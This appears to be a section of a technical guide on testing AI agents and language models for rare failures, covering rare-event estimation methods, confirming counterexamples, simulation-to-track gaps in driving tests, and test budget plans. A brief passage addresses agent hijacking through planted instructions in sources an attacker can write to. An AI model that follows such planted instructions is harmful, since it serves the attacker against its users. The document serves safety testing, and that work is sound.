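In their main example, the model writes code to compare two secret tokens, which are passwords exchanged between programs. Safe code takes the same time whatever the passwords are. A plain comparison can leak information through its running time, so it counts as a failure. Two thousand answers from the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures. With $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%.

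The method then has to work back from 4.5 to −1. Reichherzer and colleagues observed that the logarithm of the failure rate often follows a nearly straight line until failures become very common. To find where the line begins to bend, they sample answers at many values of $\alpha$ and measure how far each model has moved from the original, which doesn't require anyone to judge the answers. They then sample one batch near the upper end of the straight part and check it for failures. The token probabilities of the failed answers show how quickly each answer becomes more or less likely as $\alpha$ changes, and the average of these rates is the slope of the line.

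If the slope in the example were 1.8, the estimated failure rate of the fine-tuned model would be

$$0.121 \times e^{-1.8 \times 5.5} \approx 0.000006.$$

With a slope of 1.6, the result would be 0.000018, three times as high. A small error in the slope matters because the extrapolation covers 5.5 units. There is also no theoretical guarantee that the line stays straight over that distance.

The estimates were still fairly accurate. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement, and the median ratio of the two was close to 1. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, the method measured failure rates down to about one in 100,000 using at most about 1,000 judged answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

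The same batch can also give an importance-sampling estimate to compare with the extrapolation. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure took a single form. For longer functions, the failure took several forms, and the amplified model did not always produce all of them. Importance sampling then made some large errors that extrapolation avoided. A large disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a reason to look for missing forms of the failure, although agreement does not prove that none are missing.

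### Giving more runs to risky beginnings

A third approach samples only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, their program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in the small, risky groups and drops some from the large, safe ones, then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

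Suppose there are eight unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and two of them look risky. The program might continue four answers from each group. The four safe ones share a weight of 6/8, so each gets 3/16. The risky group now has four answers instead of two, but they still share a weight of 2/8, so each gets 1/16. If one risky answer and no safe one ends in a failure, the estimated failure probability is 1/16.

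The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups. No answer can have a weight above 1, so a single failure can't have the extreme weight that can occur with an altered model. Testers can also apply a new definition of failure to the same answers, whereas an altered model may have learned to produce only failures that fit the old definition.

Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is lower when each group contains answers with similar chances of ending in a failure. They group answers using the model's internal activity, which can indicate early whether an answer will be unsafe. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety tasks with small and large models. But if a failure begins like an ordinary answer, the program puts it in a safe group and may drop it. The estimate is then often zero and occasionally much too high.

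The last three methods need more access than most customers of a commercial model have. Yang and colleagues change the model's weights, Reichherzer and colleagues need the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, and Liu and colleagues read the model's internal activity. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can still use the forecasting method by sampling many answers to each prompt.

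### Judging an estimate of zero

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error, and the common ones work badly for rare failures. If the true probability of failure is one in a million, an estimate of zero is better by squared error than an estimate of three in a million, although it misses the risk entirely. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero has infinite error, so a method that returns zero even once has an infinite average error.

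Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$, it is

$$\int_P^{\hat P} (t - P)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents an infinite loss at zero. The exponent $\alpha$, unrelated to the one in the previous method, sets the penalty for underestimates. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. With $\alpha = 2$, its loss is almost five times as large. In either case, the estimator with the lowest expected loss is one that reports its honest best estimate.

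Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference values came from about four billion random inputs.

Two of the estimators searched for suitable inputs and reweighted them. They often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no such inputs. A third, QLD, used the numbers inside the network just before it outputs a token. It split these numbers into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if the parts were independent. This avoided zeros, but the estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

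The fourth estimator, Parulekar and Liu's own, is a form of multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of internal numbers and keeps those that bring the target token closest to being chosen. It then copies those with variations and repeats the selection with a stricter limit. If one set in ten passes each of six limits, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered, and some were much too low because the assumed distribution of the internal numbers did not fit the rarest cases.

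When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, splitting had a lower loss than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same loss on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more, QLD was better because its high estimates avoided the larger penalty. A tester who wants to avoid releasing a dangerous agent might therefore prefer QLD, while one deciding which of many suspected failures to investigate first might prefer splitting.

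## Checking found failures and dividing the test budget

A reported counterexample can be wrong. It may come from a rounding error, a simulator fault, or a situation that never arises in use, so a tester should check it before a developer starts a repair. Checking uses test runs that could have gone into finding more failures, so a limited budget has to be divided between the two.

### Repeating the run and the verdict

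The easiest check is to rerun the test with the same inputs, random seed and software versions. If nothing in the system depends on chance, the failure must recur unless the record of the test left something out. Even a small omission can prevent it from recurring. The failure on the Kongsberg boat disappeared when the testers moved the factors by 0.16% of their ranges, so they might not have been able to reproduce it from a file that rounded the inputs to two digits.

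If chance does play a part, reruns measure how often the agent fails in that situation. The original run should not count towards the rate, because the search picked it out for failing. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time whatever the situation. A search of 1,000 tests then finds about ten counterexamples, although none of the ten situations is especially dangerous. If one of them is rerun 20 times, the agent has an 82% chance of passing every time. A developer who looked for the cause in that situation would probably not find it.

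A rerun with the same software can repeat an error in the verdict, so the next check uses a separate program. The annual falsification competition has used one since 2021. Khandait and colleagues check that each submitted input lies within the allowed range, that it violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

One disagreement came from rounding. In a model of an engine's fuel control, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees, and the checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the angle was exactly 61.2. ARIsTEO had run angles slightly below the limit, but the export rounded them up because the competition's file format allows only a few digits, to keep the files small.

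Another came from the treatment of time. FalCAuN, one of the competing programs, evaluates requirements at fixed moments. Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 15 at some point, and it is 14.8 at second 20, 15.1 at second 22 and 14.7 at second 25. A program that checks every five seconds misses the 15.1 and reports a false violation. FalCAuN now also uses the highest and lowest values between those moments. This removes the error for simple formulas, but not for those with one temporal operator inside another, such as CC4, for which the checker could not confirm FalCAuN's results.

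A failure that the checker does not confirm may still be real. Part-X reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten trials, and the checker confirmed none of them. Both requirements have the 61.2-degree limit, so rounding may again be the cause. For a language-model agent, the independent check can be a person who reads the transcript or a second judge built on a different model.

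### Whether the situation can occur in use

A genuine violation may still depend on something that would never happen. Testers can discourage such results during the search. Corso and colleagues describe a modified score,

$$c'(x) = c(x) - \lambda\,p(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the usual score, $p(x)$ is the likelihood of the test and $\lambda$ sets how much likelihood counts. Since the search minimizes the score, it prefers likely tests. Another method adds a penalty when the other cars in a scenario break traffic laws.

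After the search, the tester can estimate how much a failure matters. When the factors are continuous, the exact test has no chance of recurring, so the tester must examine the region around it. Suppose real trips enter that region once in 10,000 trips, and the agent fails 12 of 40 tests drawn at random from it. The region then contributes about three failures per 100,000 trips, though with only 40 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.7 per 100,000.

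For hijacking, the tester should ask who can write to the source that contained the planted instructions, not how often the situation arises, because an attacker chooses the situation. A failure caused by text that any customer could send is more urgent than one caused by text that only the company's own staff could insert.

### Taking simulated failures to a test track

A simulator can fail to expose failures that occur in the real system, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence, or it can produce failures that do not occur in reality, which the paper calls false alarms. The paper examines 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 measured the gap in more than one way, for example by comparing both sensor data and driving behaviour, and even those measurements do not establish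 which differences change a test's verdict.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared verdicts directly. Their car ran Apollo 3.5, an early version of the open-source driving system, and had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The team built a detailed simulation of a real test track in California and varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

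Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, but close to violating tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, surrounded by other passes | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one run, the car hit the dummy. Simulated failures were much more likely than simulated passes to fail on the track. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but they may not have been, because all eight runs of simulated failures came from two tests. The team also left out simulated failures in which the pedestrian started late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

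Individual track runs differed a great deal from the simulation. The smallest distance in one test was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another test, distances ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. The robustness score was a poor guide to severity. The collision scored −0.44, while a run without a collision got a worse score of −0.92, because the car extends 2.1 metres in front of its centre but only 0.95 metres to each side.

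Repeated runs of the same test sometimes produced the same violation for different reasons. In the run with the collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it came too close because its planner switched between yielding and overtaking. Fixing only the detection fault would have left the planner fault in place.

Some of the difference came from the track, where a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so its timing was inexact. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the runs five times each, using the actual timing from the recordings. At the point where they differed most, the real and simulated paths were still 5 to 11 apart on a measure that combines metres and seconds. The repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4, although the simulator was deterministic, so Apollo or its connection to the simulator must have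 introduced variation. The simulation was good enough to suggest track tests, but it could not guarantee what the real car would do.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports later experiments designed to separate the causes. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks with obstacles. Real driving was compared with full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, and a real car whose real sensor data had virtual obstacles added. Errors in the simulated sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than errors in its simulated motion did. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced real failures best. A tester could use that method to check a collision without putting a real obstacle in front of the car, though results from a model car indoors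 may not hold for full-sized cars in traffic.

The right check also depends on the suspected fault. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator may be adequate for testing a planner but not for testing perception. They also described compressing the driving software's neural networks to run on the vehicle's hardware and then retesting in simulation. A counterexample found before compression may not apply to the compressed version in the car.

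Most tests pass in simulation, so false confidence can be a serious problem even when it is rare. Suppose that 2% of tests fail in simulation and five eighths of those would fail on the track, as in the experiment by Fremont and colleagues. If just 1% of the simulated passes would also fail on the track, they would account for 44% of all track failures. Testers should therefore run some of the passing tests on the track too, because running only the failures lets them measure false alarms but not false confidence.

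### Keeping failures as regression tests

After a developer repairs a confirmed failure, the test that exposed it can become a regression test in the fixed suite, used to check whether a later update brings the failure back. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the developer should run the test several times, because an agent that failed it in 30% of runs before the repair would still pass a single run 70% of the time if the repair had done nothing.

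Passing the test after a repair is weak evidence that the system handles similar situations. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whenever the pedestrian steps out after a delay of 6.3 to 7.7 seconds. A search finds the failure at 7 seconds, and the developer's repair works only for delays from 6.8 to 7.2 seconds. The car now passes the regression test but still fails in 71% of the original failure region.

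A few new tests nearby would reveal this. If the tester draws ten delays at random between 6 and 8 seconds, each has a 50% chance of failing, so all ten pass only 0.1% of the time. For the shop agent, nearby tests might change the customer's wording, the product or the order of requests while keeping the feature that caused the failure. If 40 random tests in the neighbourhood all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate there is about 7%. A repair can also cause failures elsewhere, so the developer should rerun the whole suite.

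### When developers tune an agent to the suite

The more often developers use a suite to choose between versions of an agent, the less reliably its results predict performance in new situations. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on 115 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 87% on average, so the company could report an improvement of seven percentage points even though all the versions are equally good.

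Leakage has a similar effect. A language model whose training data includes the tasks or their solutions may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Driving agents can also learn features of a particular set of simulated routes.

Paired tests can help detect both problems. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving routes, pairs each altered route with one that resembles the agent's training routes. The two routes have the same location and traffic and differ only in one targeted feature. If an agent completes 90% of the familiar routes but 60% of the altered ones, the alterations account for the gap. Without the familiar routes, a tester could not tell whether the agent had trouble with the alterations or with the locations. However, once the altered routes are public, developers can tune their agents to them too.

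It is safer to keep some tests secret and use them only for final comparisons. Whenever a developer sees a secret test and repairs the agent to pass it, the tester should move that test to the regression tests and write a replacement. Random runs are easier to replace, because the tester can draw new ones from the operating distribution.

### When a guided test is worth its cost

Let a random test cost 1 and violate the requirement with probability $p$. A guided test costs $c$ and violates it with probability $g$. The average cost of finding a failure is $1/p$ with random testing and $c/g$ with the search, so the search is cheaper when

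$$\frac{c}{g} < \frac{1}{p}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g > c\,p.$$

A guided test that uses three times as much of the budget as a random one must therefore find failures more than three times as often. If writing the score and tuning the search use as much of the budget as $F$ random tests, guided search is worthwhile for finding a first failure only when $F + c/g < 1/p$. With $F = 400$, $c = 3$ and $g = 1/50$, the search uses as much of the budget as 550 random tests. That is worthwhile if random testing needs 1,000 tests to find a failure, but not if it needs 500.

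When computing time is the main limit, $c$ is 1 plus the time taken to choose a test divided by the time taken to run it. If choosing takes 80 seconds, $c$ is 9 for a ten-second simulation but only about 1.02 for the satellite model that takes 84 minutes. The time spent waiting for results can matter more than the total computing time, because a company with 100 machines can run 100 random tests at once, while a search that needs each result before choosing the next test can use only one machine.

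The competition's results show how much the acceptable effort varies. The table compares random testing with CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning program, on four requirements for which CRLFal found a violation in every trial. AT6a requires the speed to stay below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds.

| Requirement | Average simulations, random | Average simulations, CRLFal | Highest acceptable $c$ |
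|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | probably over 5,000 | 30.7 | over 160 |
| CC5 | 37.4 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| AT6a | 156.6 | 33.8 | 4.6 |
| AT53 | 1.5 | 13 | 0.1 |

A guided test must also run the simulator, so $c$ cannot be much below 1 and CRLFal is never worthwhile for AT53. The table does not include the effort of setting up the program.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, derived a similar limit for systematic testing. In their model, a program's inputs fall into $k$ groups, and within each group either every input passes or every input reveals the same error. The goal is to test groups that together contain a share $x$ of all inputs. The ideal systematic method tests one input from each group, and each test takes $c$ units of time. A random test takes one unit but may fall in a group already tested.

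If the groups are equally large, the systematic method needs $xk$ tests and spends $cxk$. After $n$ random tests, the share of inputs in untested groups is about $e^{-n/k}$ on average, so random testing needs about $-k\ln(1-x)$ tests. The two costs are equal when

$$c = \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{x}.$$

To cover 90% of the inputs, a systematic test can therefore cost at most about 2.6 times as much as a random one. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul give an upper limit of

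$$\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)},$$

where $e$ is Euler's number, about 2.718. This is about 4.1 for 90% of the inputs and 37 for 99%. The limit is loose, since in their simulations the highest acceptable cost for 99% was never above 7. A real systematic method should cost even less to be worthwhile, because it cannot know the groups in advance.

Finding rare errors justifies using slower tests. When Böhme and Paul simulated a program in which most groups were tiny, 10,000 random tests found fewer than three of 20 errors on average. Each systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one, and systematic testing would still find as many errors in the same total time.

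These figures do not apply directly to falsification, because the model assumes that a failing test always fails again, and Böhme and Paul exclude searches that look for just one failing input. They also propose combining the methods by starting with random tests, which find the large groups quickly, and switching when the expected wait for a new group exceeds $c$. With equal groups, the average wait after finding $j$ of them is $k/(k-j)$ tests, so if $c$ is 5, the switch comes when 80% of the groups are known. A tester of agents can similarly start with random runs and switch to a search when new kinds of failure become rare.

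### A plan for 3,000 runs

Suppose a tester has 3,000 simulated runs to evaluate one driving agent, and the simulator is slow enough that a guided run costs about the same as a random one. One reasonable plan, in order, is:

| Stage | Runs | What the results could show |
|---|---|---|
| Random pilot | 200 | Common failures, with a 95% chance of seeing any failure if the agent fails in at least 1.5% of runs |
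| Designed suite | 300 | Failures in chosen combinations and extremes, and changes since earlier versions |
| Search | 900 | That a rare violation exists |
| Confirmation | 300 | Whether failures recur, and whether repairs work in similar situations |
| Final random runs | 1,300 | An upper limit on the failure probability in the simulator |

The pilot also helps the tester decide whether to search. If it finds ten failures in 200 random runs, a developer should repair those before anyone searches for rarer ones. If it finds none, a search is more likely to be worthwhile.

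The designed suite could combine a covering array with extreme inputs and old regression tests. Because its tests are hand-picked, passing all 300 runs does not establish an upper limit on the failure probability.

The 900 guided runs could consist of nine searches of 100 runs from different starting points. If each search has a 30% chance of finding a particular kind of failure, at least one of the nine finds it 96% of the time. If that failure occurs once in 10,000 real trips, the final 1,300 random runs would find it only 12% of the time. But if all nine searches miss it, the tester learns little about the failure probability, because nobody knows in advance how likely each search is to succeed.

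The confirmation runs can cover five kinds of failure. For each kind, the tester runs the original test 20 times before the repair and 40 new, similar tests after it. If the search finds 15 counterexamples, the tester should group those that appear to have the same cause, then confirm one from each group.

The final random runs come after all repairs, because their results apply only to the version tested. If none of the 1,300 runs fails, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.23% on the failure rate. With one failure the limit is 0.36%, and with three it is 0.60%.

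The tester should decide beforehand how many failures are acceptable. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs has a 48% chance of failing at least once in the 1,300 runs of the final stage. If the developer repairs that failure and the tester then draws another 1,300 runs, the plan goes over budget. Accepting one failure in advance avoids this, but the tester can then claim only the higher limit.

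Including dangerous situations in the final stage and reweighting the results can give a looser limit on the failure rate than the same number of ordinary random runs. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw some tests from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the operating distribution. If half the tests come from each, no failure can have a weight above 2. Their method gives an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence, but when none of 1,300 runs fails, that limit is 1.3%, almost six times the limit from ordinary random runs. The method becomes more competitive with many more runs, when a few failures would otherwise leave the estimate uncertain.

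None of these limits applies directly to real roads. In the experiment by Fremont and colleagues, eight people spent half a day setting up the track and another half day on about 25 runs. In one such day, a team could run five scenarios that had failed in simulation three times each, and five that had passed twice each.

### Changing the split for different purposes

The best division depends on the decision that the tests have to support:

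| Stage | General plan | Comparing two agents | Debugging | Approving release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pilot | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Designed suite | 300 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Search | 900 | 400 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Confirmation | 300 | 200 | 800 | 100 |
| Final random runs | 1,300 | 1,800 | 0 | 2,200 |

To compare two agents, the tester runs both on the same 300 designed tests and the same 900 random situations. Situations that both pass or both fail do not show which agent is more reliable. If one agent fails alone in 20 of the random situations and the other fails alone in six, equally reliable agents would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The tester also runs the searches on both agents with the same settings, mainly to learn what kinds of failure each has.

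For debugging, a failure rate is less useful than a varied list of confirmed failures, so most of the budget goes to search and confirmation. The tester should reward variety in the search or restart it after each failure it finds.

When the goal is to approve a release, most of the runs should come from the operating distribution, and someone other than the developer should draw them. If 2,200 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.14%. Demonstrating a standard of one failure in 10,000 runs by random testing would take about 30,000 runs, which this budget can't cover however it is divided. A company that must meet that standard needs a larger budget, other evidence about the design, or a more limited release.

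### What to report

Readers can judge the results only if the tester discloses how they arose. A report should give:

- the versions of the agent, the simulator and any judge, the exact requirement, the limits of the test space, and the source of the operating distribution
- the number of runs in each stage, including tuning runs, unsuccessful searches and runs that the tester discarded
- the rules for stopping and for accepting the agent, and whether the tester set them before seeing results
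- for each failure, the inputs at full precision, the random seed, the number of reruns that failed, and the result of the independent check
- which failures and passes the testers tried on the real system, what happened, and which ones they could not try
- which tests the developers had already seen or might have included in training data, and how many versions of the agent they scored on the suite.

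If the last stage of the 3,000-run plan produced no failures, the result could accurately be stated as "In 1,300 simulated trips drawn from the stated distribution, this version never violated the requirement, so its failure probability in the simulator is below 0.23% with 95% confidence." The report should put the search results next to that sentence, because a developer may know of an unrepaired failure too rare to appear in 1,300 trips.
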